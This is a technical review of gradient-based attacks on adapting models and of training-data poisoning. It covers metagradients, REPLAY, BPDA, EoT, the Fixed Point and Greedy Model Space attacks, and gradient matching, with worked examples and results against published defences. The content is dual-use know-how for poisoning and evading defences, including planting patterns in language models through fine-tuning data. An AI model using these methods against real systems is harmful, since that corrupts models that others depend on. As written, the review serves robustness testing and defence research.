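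$$a_T = \frac{\partial L_{\text{att}}}{\partial s_T}, \qquad a_t = a_{t+1}\,\frac{\partial U(s_t, x_t)}{\partial s_t}, \qquad \frac{dL_{\text{att}}}{dx_t} = a_{t+1}\,\frac{\partial U(s_t, x_t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

If the same input enters at several steps, the attacker adds up its gradient contributions from those steps. The software differentiates through one step at a time, rebuilding that step's activations and then discarding them. This reduces memory to about $|A| + T(|\theta| + |v|)$, a large saving because activations usually take far more memory than parameters.

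Many adapting models have states small enough to save. Tent changes less than 1% of its parameters. In a network with 25 million parameters, that is at most 250,000 numbers, or one megabyte, so a thousand saved states fit in a gigabyte, or two with momentum. Memory becomes a problem when the update changes all of a large network. With the common optimiser Adam, which keeps two running averages for every parameter, one state of a 124-million-parameter language model takes about 1.5 gigabytes, and 1,024 states take 1.5 terabytes.

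### Keeping only the last few steps

Truncated unrolling differentiates through the last $K$ updates and treats the state before them as a constant, so the backward pass in the recursion above stops at $a_{T-K}$. *PERK* (2025), a method in which a language model learns a long text by gradient steps at test time, uses truncated unrolling in training because full unrolling needs memory proportional to the number of inner steps.

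The loss from truncation depends on the factor between steps. In the example at $x = 2$, keeping three of the ten steps recovers 75% of the derivative with the right sign, which is enough for an attacker who takes many small steps. At $x = 5$, the same truncation recovers 30%.

Truncation does more harm when the attacker's input comes early. Suppose the attacker sends a 2 once and the model then updates on ten honest inputs of 1. Each honest update multiplies the attacker's effect by 0.9, so the derivative of the final weight with respect to the attacker's input is $-0.3 \times 0.9^{10}$, or −0.105. Truncating to the last five steps gives exactly zero, because the attacker's input lies outside the window. Someone who tests a model with persistent state this way could wrongly report that it forgets early inputs, when the truncation had left them out of the gradient.

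Another kind of truncation keeps every step but simplifies the product of factors. *Binomial Gradient-Based Meta-Learning for Enhanced Meta-Gradient Estimation* (2026) expands the product and drops the terms that contain more than a chosen number of second-derivative matrices, which lets a computer evaluate many terms in parallel. The approximation is accurate when each factor is close to 1. If $\eta x^2 = 0.01$, the product over ten steps is 0.9044, and keeping terms up to second order gives 0.9045. If $\eta x^2 = 0.4$, as in the example at $x = 2$, the product is 0.006, but the same approximation gives 4.2.

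### MetaPoison: two steps and many surrogates

The best-known early attack built on truncation is MetaPoison, from 2020, in which Huang and colleagues unrolled two steps. Earlier work on poisoning deep networks had unrolled between 60 and 200, and unrolling a complete training run would have required about 100,000.

They stopped there partly because of a published proof that, under mild conditions, the error of a truncated gradient falls exponentially as more steps are kept. Rounding error grows with every step, so most of the usable signal should lie in the last few steps of the run. In the example, the error follows this pattern at $x = 2$, where the missing share shrinks by a factor of roughly 0.6 per step kept, but not at $x = 5$. They also argued that even a perfect gradient through one particular run fits the images to that run.

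To guard against this, the attack uses 24 surrogates whose training is staggered by one epoch, or one pass through the training data. Each of the 60 rounds adjusts the images once, then trains every surrogate for one more epoch on clean data. Any surrogate that reaches the end of its training restarts from new random weights.

Huang and colleagues counted the cost as 2 unrolled steps × 2 for differentiating back through them × 60 rounds × 24 surrogates, or 5,760 forward and backward passes per poisoned image. Crafting 500 images took about six GPU-hours. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, also counted the extra clean epoch in each round, which makes the sum

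$$3 \times 2 \times 60 \times 24 = 8{,}640$$

epochs' worth of ordinary training, before any pretraining of the surrogates. They considered this out of reach for ImageNet and turned to matching gradients instead, which needs no unrolling.

### Running the learner backwards

Step-wise differentiation needs past states, and in principle the attacker could recompute them from later ones. *Reversible learning*, which Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams proposed in 2015, does this for gradient descent with momentum. The forward step is

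$$v_{t+1} = \gamma v_t - \nabla L(\theta_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha v_{t+1},$$

with $\gamma$ below 1, and its inverse is

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t+1} - \alpha v_{t+1}, \qquad v_t = \frac{v_{t+1} + \nabla L(\theta_t)}{\gamma}.$$

The learner can use the velocity $v$ to recover its earlier parameters, so it needs to store only its final state. Without momentum, undoing a gradient step requires the gradient at the old parameters, which are unknown. Engstrom and colleagues list ordinary stochastic gradient descent among the methods that can't be reversed for this reason.

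Reversing the updates is vulnerable to rounding error, because learning brings different starting points closer together and reversal has to separate them again. The one-parameter model is simple enough to reverse without momentum, using $w_t = (w_{t+1} - 0.2)/0.6$ at $x = 2$. After ten steps the weight is 0.50302. If the computer keeps two decimals, it stores 0.50, and the reversed rule returns 0.50 at every earlier step, so the true starting value of 1 cannot be recovered. With momentum, each reversed step divides by $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a hundred steps multiply an error in the velocity by about 38,000. Exact reversal therefore needs a fixed-precision number format and some way to keep the digits lost to rounding, and Engstrom and colleagues note that current large-scale training does not support such a format.

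### Differentiating the minimum instead of the path

Implicit differentiation ignores how the learner reached its parameters and asks only how the end point moves. At a minimum $\theta^*$ of the adaptation loss the gradient is zero. If $x$ changes slightly, $\theta^*$ has to shift so that the gradient stays zero, which gives

$$\nabla^2_\theta L_{\text{adapt}}\,\frac{d\theta^*}{dx} + \nabla_x\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adapt}} = 0
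\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
\frac{d\theta^*}{dx} = -\big(\nabla^2_\theta L_{\text{adapt}}\big)^{-1}\,\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adapt}}.$$

(The mixed derivative here has one row per parameter, so it is the transpose of the one in the one-step formula.) The calculation uses no intermediate states, so memory use does not grow with the number of steps.

In exchange, the attacker needs the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For ten million parameters that matrix has $10^{14}$ entries, so practical versions approximate its inverse, usually losing some accuracy. The inverse may not exist. *NoiseRater* (2026), which uses this formula to learn which noise samples are useful for training image generators, assumes that the inner loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction. This assumption guarantees an invertible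 Hessian and a single minimum, but a neural network's loss does not satisfy it.

In the one-parameter model the Hessian is $x^2$ and the formula gives $-1/x^2$. The table compares it with the true derivative of the weight.

| Case | True derivative | Implicit formula |
|---|---|---|
| $x = 2$, ten updates | −0.269 | −0.25 |
| $x = 2$, one update | −0.3 | −0.55 if taken at the actual weight, 0.8 |
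| $x = 5$, ten updates | about 310 | −0.04 |
| $x = 0$ | −0.1 × (number of updates), with the sign reversed | No value, since the Hessian is zero |

With ten updates at $x = 2$, the learner has almost converged and the formula is 7% off. After a single update, the usual case in test-time adaptation, it is too large by a factor of nearly two. At $x = 5$, it describes a minimum that the learner is moving away from. The formula also does not account for anything that affects only the learner's path, such as the learning rate or the order of the inputs.

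### REPLAY: recomputing the states

Engstrom and colleagues return to the exact step-wise gradient but store only a few of the states. If the update is deterministic, rerunning fifteen steps from a saved state 960 recovers state 975. Their algorithm, REPLAY, schedules these reruns so that the states become available in reverse order.

For 1,024 steps and a branching factor $k = 32$, REPLAY first runs all the steps to produce the final state and the first backward vector. It then does a second run, saving every 32nd state. Next, it restores the last saved state, reruns the 32 steps after it while keeping all their states, differentiates back through them and deletes those states. It repeats this for each earlier segment until it reaches the beginning, which reruns every step once more. With a smaller $k$, the segments are too long to keep whole, so the algorithm splits each one again in the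 same way.

In general REPLAY holds about $k\log_k T$ states and needs $1 + \log_k T$ training runs. For 1,024 steps this gives:

| Method | Stored states | Training runs | Storage for a 124-million-parameter model with Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store every state | 1,024 | 1 | 1.5 TB |
| REPLAY, $k = 2$ | about 20 | 11 | 30 GB |
| REPLAY, $k = 4$ | about 20 | 6 | 30 GB |
| REPLAY, $k = 32$ | about 64 | 3 | 95 GB |

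By these formulas, a factor of 4 needs the same storage as a factor of 2 but about half the runs, so there is little reason to choose 2. The run counts exclude the backward pass. Differentiating through a backward pass takes two to three times as many operations as the backward pass itself, and the 2025 implementation needed higher-precision arithmetic than ordinary training.

Rerunning works only if it reproduces the same states, so the attacker must fix the order of the data, the random crops and every other source of randomness. The gradient is then exact for one simulated run. If the victim's update uses different random numbers, the attacker has to average over several runs, as MetaPoison does with its surrogate models.

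### When an exact gradient is useless

REPLAY solves the memory problem but does not stop the factors from exploding. When Engstrom and colleagues applied it to standard training routines, the metagradients were often infinite and generally did not help optimisation. They attributed this to how erratically the result of training changes with the training data, which means the slope at one point predicts little about the next.

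They call a routine *metasmooth* if its result changes steadily, and they measure this with three training runs and no metagradients. Pick a random direction $v$ in which to alter the data and a small distance $h$. Train once on the original data, once after a shift of $hv$ and once after a shift of $2hv$, with all randomness fixed, to get parameters $\theta^{(0)}$, $\theta^{(1)}$ and $\theta^{(2)}$. The score is

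$$\hat S = \sum_i \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}\;\mathrm{sgn}\big(\theta^{(1)}_i - \theta^{(0)}_i\big)\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\theta^{(2)}_i - \theta^{(1)}_i\big), \qquad d_i = \big|\theta^{(2)}_i - \theta^{(0)}_i\big|.$$

The score is an average over parameters, weighted by how far each one moved overall. A parameter counts as +1 if both shifts moved it in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. Suppose one parameter goes from 0 to 0.3 to 0.5 and another from 0 to 0.2 to 0.1. The first counts as +1 with weight 0.5 and the second as −1 with weight 0.1, so the score is $(0.5 - 0.1)/0.6$, or about 0.67. A routine scores 1 if no parameter reverses direction.

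The score uses only signs, which makes it easy to read but means it can miss instability. In the one-parameter model with ten updates, moving $x$ from 5 to 5.1 to 5.2 takes the final weight from 46 to 89 to 167. The weight rises both times, so the score is a perfect 1, even though the slope nearly doubles and the learner is diverging. A tester should also look at the size of the metagradient.

Engstrom and colleagues tested design changes on ResNet-9, a small image classifier, by perturbing 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Training became smoother when they widened the layers, placed batch normalisation before the activation function and scaled down the network's final output. For the poisoning experiment they also replaced max pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each patch, with average pooling. With Adam, they added a small constant inside the square root that the optimiser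 divides by, because the derivative of a square root is infinite at zero. The smoothest training routines were nearly as accurate as the best ones, and gradient ascent increased the validation loss more on smoother routines.

Someone who designs the training routine can make these changes, but an attacker cannot change the victim's update rule and can only smooth the copy used for the simulation.

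### Poisoning through a whole training run

The paper's poisoning experiment shows how much that matters. The attacker may replace 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, or 2.5%, and wants the trained network to do badly on test images in general. In each round, the researchers trained a new network from random weights on reshuffled data, used REPLAY to compute the gradient of the validation loss with respect to every pixel of the 1,000 images, and moved each pixel in the direction of its gradient's sign.

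Test accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches when trained on clean data. Gradient Cancelling, the strongest earlier attack, lowered accuracy by less than one point under the same rules. The drop reported in its original experiments was larger, but those experiments used pixel values outside the range of a real image.

These results all came from the metasmooth routine. When the researchers put the same poisoned images into the training set of an ordinary network, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. This drop of about ten points was roughly four points smaller than the drop under the metasmooth routine. That is good evidence that an attack optimised on a smoothed surrogate can still work on a network that is harder to optimise against, at least when the two are otherwise similar.

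The experiment is a poor guide to how much damage an update attack would do. The network trains on each poisoned image once per epoch for many epochs, while an adapting model usually meets an input once. The attacker in the experiment could also change the images beyond recognition and alter their labels, neither of which MetaPoison allows.

### Cheaper metagradients, and the scale they allow

Since 2025 most progress has come from making the double backward pass cheaper. For a single step, an attacker can avoid it. *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) uses a finite-difference approximation, which for an update attack would take the form

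$$\big[\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adapt}}(\theta, x)\big]\,u \approx \frac{\nabla_x L_{\text{adapt}}(\theta + \epsilon u, x) - \nabla_x L_{\text{adapt}}(\theta - \epsilon u, x)}{2\epsilon},$$

where $u$ is the query's gradient at the updated parameters. Both terms on the right are ordinary input gradients. In the one-parameter model at $x = 2$, $u$ is −0.2. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ the two gradients are 0.9408 and 1.0608, their difference divided by 0.2 is −0.6, and multiplying by $-\eta$ gives 0.06, the same as the exact answer.

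For longer chains, Kemaev and colleagues change the order of differentiation. Standard software differentiates backwards through a backward pass and has to store the activations of both passes. Because the matrix of second derivatives is symmetric, the software can instead compute its product with a vector by carrying that vector forwards through a single backward pass, which requires far less storage. On language models of 57 to 306 million parameters with two to eight inner steps, this reduced working memory by about 75% or more in 80% of the configurations and reduced running time by a median of 12%. The memory figure excludes the stored states, which still grow with the number of steps. They also report savings for models of up to 16 billion parameters, but from one billion upwards the standard version used for comparison is far too large for any available machine.

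Language models posed a further problem because the fast attention routines that make long texts practical did not support differentiating through the backward pass. Engstrom and colleagues listed this among REPLAY's limitations. *GradMem* (2026), whose model writes a text into memory by gradient descent at test time, partly addressed it by cutting the backward pass for 1,024 tokens from about 1,000 to 600 milliseconds and its memory use from 60 to 30 gigabytes. *FlashBoB* (Givans, Crawshaw and Liu, 2026) then computed the exact double backward pass of one attention layer for 262,144 tokens on a single 80-gigabyte GPU, whereas the ordinary PyTorch version ran out of memory at 8,192. In ten complete models, *FlashBoB*'s routine made second-order steps 1.6 to 3.8 times as fast as the best exact alternative and allowed texts two to eight times as long.

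MetaPoison succeeded with two steps, but it is unclear whether using many steps justifies the extra memory and time. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a text generator so that fine-tuning a model on its output would put a chosen pattern in the model's weights. They differentiated through 1, 8 or 96 steps of training GPT-2. Only a generator trained through 96 steps reproduced a 42-pixel pattern perfectly, but the overall link between the number of steps and success was weak.

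The choice of optimiser made a clearer difference. Metagradients through Adam worked, while those through plain gradient descent failed even after the researchers tried up to 14 learning rates. For one step of plain gradient descent, the metagradient with respect to an example's weight is the dot product of the example's gradient and the target's. Adam rescales each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients, and that rescaling also depends on the data. So even an exact simulation can mislead if it uses the wrong optimiser.

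Exact metagradients can also be checked against retraining. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) used them to predict how a model's loss on single queries would change if random training examples were removed, then retrained 300 models to test the predictions. For a ten-million-parameter ResNet-9, the rank correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a 92-million-parameter language model, fine-tuned from a fixed starting point on 2,048 short texts, it was above 0.99 in both cases. ResNet-9's weaker result at 5% is consistent with the gradient being accurate only for small changes to the data. An attacker making large changes would have to recompute it as the data changes.

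Each query needs its own REPLAY pass, so finding out which of many users an input endangers takes many passes. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues tried to share 50 passes among 500 queries, and with 1% of the data removed the correlations dropped to 0.34 and 0.39. An attacker who wants to raise the average loss needs only one pass per gradient, because differentiation is linear and a single pass gives the gradient of a weighted sum of any number of queries.

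The reported experiments vary widely in how far back the gradient travels:

| Work | Model | Steps the gradient passes through |
|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues, poisoning | ResNet-9 | The whole training run |
| Engstrom and colleagues, data selection | CLIP, which matches images with captions | The last 325 or so of 3,125 |
| Engstrom and colleagues, data selection | Gemma-2B, a language model with a small trainable add-on | About the last 150 |
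| Chen, Golubovic and colleagues | Language model, 92 million parameters | The whole fine-tuning run |
| Thrush and colleagues | GPT-2 | Up to 96 |
| Thrush and colleagues | Llama 3.2 | 1, because of limited computing power |

In the CLIP and Gemma-2B experiments, the adjustable data weights enter at a single step near the end of training, so the gradient only has to go back to that step. These experiments therefore don't show differentiation through thousands of steps of a billion-parameter model, despite the headline scale of billions of parameters and thousands of steps. *GUILD* (2026) has since used REPLAY to estimate how individual demonstrations affect a robot's learned behaviour, by differentiating through the policy's training.

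An image classifier that adapts its normalisation layers updates few parameters and often takes only one step per batch, so a tester can usually compute the exact gradient over hundreds of batches. For a large language model that updates much of its network over a long text, the practical choices are to compute the gradient over a short window or to use a smaller surrogate model.

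## Attacking when the update cannot usefully be differentiated

An exact metagradient requires an update that varies smoothly with its inputs and that the attacker can reproduce. Many update rules don't meet one or both of these conditions. The software may still return a gradient, but it can be zero, enormous or specific to a single run, and a search that follows it finds few effective attacks. A tester who doesn't notice the problem will mistake the failed search for evidence that the model is robust.

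### Where the gradient goes wrong

One obstacle to differentiating an update is a hard choice inside it. Some successors of Tent, for example, update only on inputs whose entropy falls below a threshold. A tiny change to an input almost never changes that decision, so the decision's derivative is zero wherever it exists. Runtime Masking and Cleansing (RMC), a defence from 2020, has the same property. For each incoming image, it finds the 1,024 most similar examples in a store of labelled training images and adversarial examples, and fine-tunes the model on them before answering. The incoming image affects the update only through this selection, so the gradient through the update is zero almost everywhere, even though a different image could lead to a quite different model.

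The one-parameter model shows how this affects a test. Suppose it takes a single step from $w = 1$, as before, but skips any input on which its error exceeds 0.8, and the attacker wants to lower its prediction for an honest input of 1. The prediction falls by $0.1\,x(x-1)$ if the model accepts the attacker's input $x$, and stays the same if it skips it. At $x = 2$ the error is 1, so the model skips the input, and both the damage and its gradient are zero. A gradient search that starts there never moves, even though $x = 1.8$ would lower the prediction by 0.144. A finite-difference check doesn't reveal the problem, because the zero gradient is correct and the check also returns zero.

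When an update runs many solver steps, the gradient through them can vanish or explode even if every step is smooth. Defences that retrain the network for each test set also use random numbers that the attacker cannot see. Inputs tuned to one simulated draw of those numbers may fail on the real one, so a test with a single simulation understates the damage an attacker could do.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences, accepted at one conference, that claimed to resist attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven owed their apparent robustness to gradients that were missing, random, vanishing or exploding, and the paper's new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. One defence replaced each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, a step that has no useful derivative. Combined with training on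 adversarial examples, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 80% against its designers' attack but 30% against a better one, well below the accuracy of a network with the same kind of training and no encoding.

### Approximating the backward pass

The better attack used *Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation* (BPDA). The attacker runs the true system forwards, but on the way back replaces the troublesome component $g$ with a smooth function that behaves similarly. If $g$ cleans up an image before it reaches a fixed classifier $f$, then $g(x) \approx x$ and the identity will do:

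$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}.$$

The forward pass has to stay exact. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both the forward and backward passes, the attack became many times weaker or failed.

In the one-parameter model, the attacker can replace the skip rule on the backward pass with the smooth curve $\sigma((1.8 - x)/0.2)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises gradually from 0 to 1. At $x = 2$ the curve's slope is −0.98. Multiplying this by $0.1\,x(x-1) = 0.2$ gives a gradient of about −0.20, so the attacker lowers $x$. Just below 1.8 the gradient is about +0.08, so the attacker raises $x$ again. The search moves back and forth around the threshold, and the attacker keeps the most damaging input that the model accepted.

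An update rule as a whole has no such stand-in. It takes in images and returns parameters, so the identity function cannot replace it. Chen and colleagues concluded that BPDA does not carry over to models that learn from test inputs. That conclusion is reasonable for RMC or complete retraining, but a tester can still smooth a single threshold inside an otherwise differentiable update.

BPDA also weakens as the inner procedure gets longer, because the approximation errors accumulate. Suppose an attacker of the unguarded one-parameter model assumes that each step carries earlier changes in the weight forward in full. At $x = 2$, each step actually multiplies those changes by 0.6. Over ten steps, the approximate derivative of the final weight is −1.50, while the true one is −0.27. With one parameter, only the size is wrong, which hardly matters to an attacker who uses the sign. In a network,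 each direction has its own factor, so the approximate gradient can point in a completely different direction from the true one.

Some defences clean up the input before classifying it. Defense-GAN (2018) used gradient descent to find the closest image that a generator network could produce, and classified that image instead. Athalye and colleagues showed that a perfect search for the closest image would offer no protection, but BPDA succeeded only 45% of the time against the imperfect search. *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (2019) proposed a defence that perturbs each input with an inner attack before classifying it. In the paper's evaluation, BPDA found adversarial examples when the inner attack had too few steps, but failed when it had more. That failure could mean that the model was more robust or only that the gradient was worse.

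Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) studied nine defences in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* and used two methods to avoid differentiating through long loops. For a defence that cleans an image in several steps, they averaged the classifier's gradients over all the intermediate images, which pushes each image towards a wrong answer. For another defence, which ran 20 steps, they crafted inputs on a 5-step version and tested them on the full one. These inputs left one network 61.1% accurate, compared with 65.9% for inputs crafted on the fixed model.

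An attacker may also have to choose which inputs to send and how many copies of each. These counts are whole numbers, so the attacker cannot differentiate with respect to them. Engstrom and colleagues handled a similar choice when selecting training data. They gave every candidate a continuous weight at one training step and computed the metagradient with all the weights at zero. They then used its sign to decide whether to add or remove one copy of each candidate in a random subset. They wanted to lower the model's loss, so an attacker who wants to raise it would reverse the sign.

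### Averaging over randomness

When the update uses random numbers $r$ that the attacker cannot see, the attacker can optimise the average result. *Expectation over Transformation* (EoT) uses the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L_{\text{att}}(U(\theta, x, r), q)\big] = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_x L_{\text{att}}(U(\theta, x, r), q)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_x L_{\text{att}}(U(\theta, x, r_j), q).$$

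Expectation over transformation was designed for random changes to an image, such as rotations, but *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) notes that it works for any randomised function.

The attacker should draw new random numbers at every step. Athalye and colleagues tested a defence that randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had attacked it using a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, which left it 32.8% accurate, and had dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. Their attack overfit to those patterns, much as images tuned on a single surrogate overfit to that surrogate. When Athalye and colleagues drew new patterns at every step, accuracy fell to zero.

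EoT takes a lot of compute when the inner procedure is long, because every sample requires a complete run. Against one defence, Croce and colleagues averaged over 200 runs at each of ten attack steps, or 2,000 runs per image, and a single run took 176 times as long as ordinary classification.

The samples can also disagree more as the chain grows. Suppose the one-parameter model takes either ten or eleven updates, with equal probability. At $x = 2$ the derivative of the final weight is −0.269 or −0.262, so one sample is enough. At $x = 5$, where every update overshoots, the derivative is +310 or −511. The average is about −101, but half of single samples have the wrong sign, and it takes about 17 samples to reduce the standard error to the size of the average. Each further halving of the error takes four times as many samples.

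### The Fixed Point Attack

An attacker can avoid differentiating the update by running it and attacking the model that comes out. Chen and colleagues adapted a method for bilevel problems into the *Fixed Point Attack* (FPA), for the game in which the referee scores the attacker's own inputs:

1. Start from the base model $\theta^{(0)}$ and the clean test inputs.
2. Hold the current model fixed and use PGD to find inputs that maximise its loss: $A^{(i)} = \arg\max_{A \in S} L_{\text{att}}(\theta^{(i)}, A)$.
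3. Run the update rule on those inputs to get the next model, $\theta^{(i+1)} = U(\theta^{(0)}, A^{(i)})$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and keep the inputs that did most damage to the model they themselves produced.

With a single round, this is a *transfer attack*: the attacker crafts inputs on the base model and hopes they also work on the updated one. More rounds help if the process settles on inputs that fool the model produced by updating on them, but nothing in step 2 pushes it towards such inputs.

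Suppose the attacker has only three perturbations to choose from, A, B and C. The table gives the loss on each perturbation for the base model and for the three models produced by updating it on A, B or C.

| Model | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Updated on A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Updated on B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Updated on C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

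FPA starts with A, the input with the highest loss on the base model. The model updates on A, and its loss there drops to 0.1. B now has the highest loss, so FPA switches to B, but the model updates on B and that loss also drops to 0.1. FPA then returns to A and keeps alternating between the two. It never tries C, where the loss would still be 0.6 after the update.

### The Greedy Model Space Attack

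C works because it does reasonably well against every model in the table. Chen and colleagues made this the goal, asking for inputs that would still fool the model if it had updated on slightly different ones:

$$\max_{A \in S}\;\min_{\bar A \in \mathcal{N}(A)} L_{\text{att}}\big(U(\theta, \bar A),\, A\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(A)$ is the collection of input sets close to $A$, and the models that result from learning on these sets make up a *model space*. Because $A$ no longer has to be the exact set that the model learned from, the attacker can hold the models fixed while adjusting $A$. The approach relies on adversarial examples transferring between similar models.

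Searching every neighbour of $A$ would be impossible, so the *Greedy Model Space Attack* (GMSA) uses the models from earlier rounds instead. It follows the same steps as FPA except that step 2 attacks all of them together. GMSA-AVG maximises their average loss and GMSA-MIN the smallest loss among them:

$$\frac{1}{i+1}\sum_{j=0}^{i} L_{\text{att}}(\theta^{(j)}, A) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_{0\le j\le i} L_{\text{att}}(\theta^{(j)}, A).$$

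In the example, GMSA-AVG picks A, then B, and then C, whose average loss over the three models so far is 0.7, compared with 0.63 for A and 0.53 for B. GMSA-MIN picks C a round earlier, because by then A's smallest loss is 0.1 and B's is 0.6. Neither method guarantees that the model will do badly on C after being updated on it, so both still have to run the update and check.

Attacking more models takes more computation. With ten rounds of 100 PGD steps, FPA needs 1,000 passes through a network per image and GMSA-AVG needs 5,500. GMSA-MIN needs 38,500, because it is harder to optimise and Chen and colleagues gave it more steps as the number of models grew. All three also have to simulate the update ten times, which may mean training ten networks.

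### Results on RMC, DENT and URejectron

These are the percentages of CIFAR-10 images classified correctly under each attack, when the attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255. AutoAttack is a standard collection of attacks on fixed models. Here the attacker ran it on a fixed model and sent the resulting images to the defence. DANN is a network that Chen and colleagues retrained for each test set so that its internal features would look alike for training and test images.

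| Defence | Base model, not updated | AutoAttack, transferred | FPA | GMSA-AVG | GMSA-MIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, ordinary base model | 0.0 | 94.2 | 8.5 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| RMC, adversarially trained base model | 44.3 | 77.9 | 40.8 | 42.5 | 39.6 |
| DENT, most robust of seven base models | 58.0 | 64.4 | 59.3 | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| DANN | 0.0 | 66.6 | 54.0 | 5.5 | 8.6 |

RMC seemed to make an ordinary network highly robust, but attacks that simulated the update removed nearly all of that robustness. An adversarially trained base model did worse with RMC than without it, and the gap persisted over five repetitions. FPA caused most of the loss in robustness in both cases, so these results are weak evidence for GMSA in particular.

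DENT is even weaker evidence. When its designers ran AutoAttack directly against the adapting model, DENT appeared to add more than 20 points to the accuracy of adversarially trained networks. Chen and colleagues tried several attacks on each of seven networks, and under the strongest one for each, DENT's effect ranged from lowering accuracy by 0.6 points to raising it by 2.4. But ordinary PGD on the fixed model, which did not simulate the update, came within a point of the best result on every network. The choice of loss probably explains this. Chen and colleagues ran PGD 14 times per image and kept the result that the model misclassified most confidently. DENT learns by lowering entropy, and a very confident prediction has almost none left to lower, so the update barely corrects the mistake.

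The evidence for attacking many models comes from DANN. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 54.0% under FPA and 5.5% under GMSA. On handwritten digits, its accuracy was 96.8% under FPA, 79.4% under GMSA-AVG and 6.2% under GMSA-MIN. Since neither version of GMSA was the stronger attack on both datasets, a tester should run both.

URejectron, also from 2020, rejects suspicious inputs instead of relabelling them. It trains a second network to distinguish the test inputs from the training data and gives no answer for those that look different. Its guarantees cover simpler classes of model than deep networks. Chen and colleagues found that, on photographs of traffic signs, it caught adversarial examples made with PGD but accepted those made with the Carlini–Wagner attack, another standard method, which caused many errors. It also rejected every image in a set that they had only brightened slightly, although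 the underlying classifier got 98.9% of those right. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* that these were only transfer attacks, a weak form of GMSA.

In *Two Heads are Better than One* (2023), Palumbo, Guo and colleagues later ran GMSA on URejectron with a loss aimed at the rejecting network. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 14.5% even at the most favourable setting, which rejected nothing.

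Palumbo and colleagues also found that GMSA's strength depends on its loss function. Their defence retrains on the test inputs and rejects any that lie close to a decision boundary, and rejecting an altered input counts as a success. GMSA with ordinary cross-entropy reduced the defence's accuracy only to 85.3%, while transferred AutoAttack, a much simpler method, reduced it to 75.6%. Cross-entropy rewards any wrong answer, including those near a boundary, which the model then rejects. With an added term that favours wrong answers far from a boundary, GMSA reduced accuracy to 73.9%.

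GMSA's gradient comes only from the direct effect of an input on its own classification, so it cannot guide an attack on another user's unaltered query. For each fixed model, the loss on that query does not depend on the attacker's inputs, and the gradient is therefore zero. These experiments do not test this case.

### Gradient matching

For someone else's query, an attacker can try to imitate the gradient that would do the damage. If the attacker could add the query to the training data with a false label, ordinary training would teach the model the false answer. In *Witches' Brew*, from 2020, Geiping and colleagues altered other images so that their training gradient pointed the same way. They minimised

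$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta, \theta) = 1 - \cos\!\Big(\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x^t, y^{\text{adv}}),\; \sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_i + \Delta_i, y_i)\Big),$$

where $x^t$ is the target image, $y^{\text{adv}}$ the false label, and $\Delta_i$ the small change to the $i$-th of $P$ poisoned images, which keep their correct labels. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction.

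The attack takes one clean, fully trained network and keeps its parameters fixed. It selects training images that already belong to the class $y^{\text{adv}}$ and adjusts their perturbations 250 times from each of eight random starts, keeping the set with the lowest $\mathcal{B}$. Each adjustment differentiates the parameter gradient once with respect to the pixels, so the attack still computes a mixed second derivative. But it never simulates a training step, so the full training procedure need not be differentiable.

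Geiping and colleagues proved that when the two gradients have a positive cosine, a small enough training step lowers the attacker's loss, and that a larger cosine permits a larger step. The proof requires the alignment to last throughout training, but the attack creates it at only one setting of the parameters. In their experiment, the average cosine stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data and was consistently negative on clean data.

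Random cropping and flipping of the training images reduced the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 32.5%. When the attacker also applied random crops and flips while crafting the images, which amounts to EoT, the rate rose to 91.3%.

Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison would need over 500 GPU-days to poison ImageNet, while gradient matching took under four GPU-hours. Changing 0.05% of the training images by at most 8 levels per pixel made a newly trained ResNet-18 give the target image the false label 80% of the time. Success depended on the surrogate network used to craft the images. In a CIFAR-10 benchmark, images crafted on a ResNet-18 worked on 45% of targets when the attacked model was also a ResNet-18, but on only 8% when it was a VGG11. Crafting the images on six networks of three types raised the VGG11 figure to 35%.

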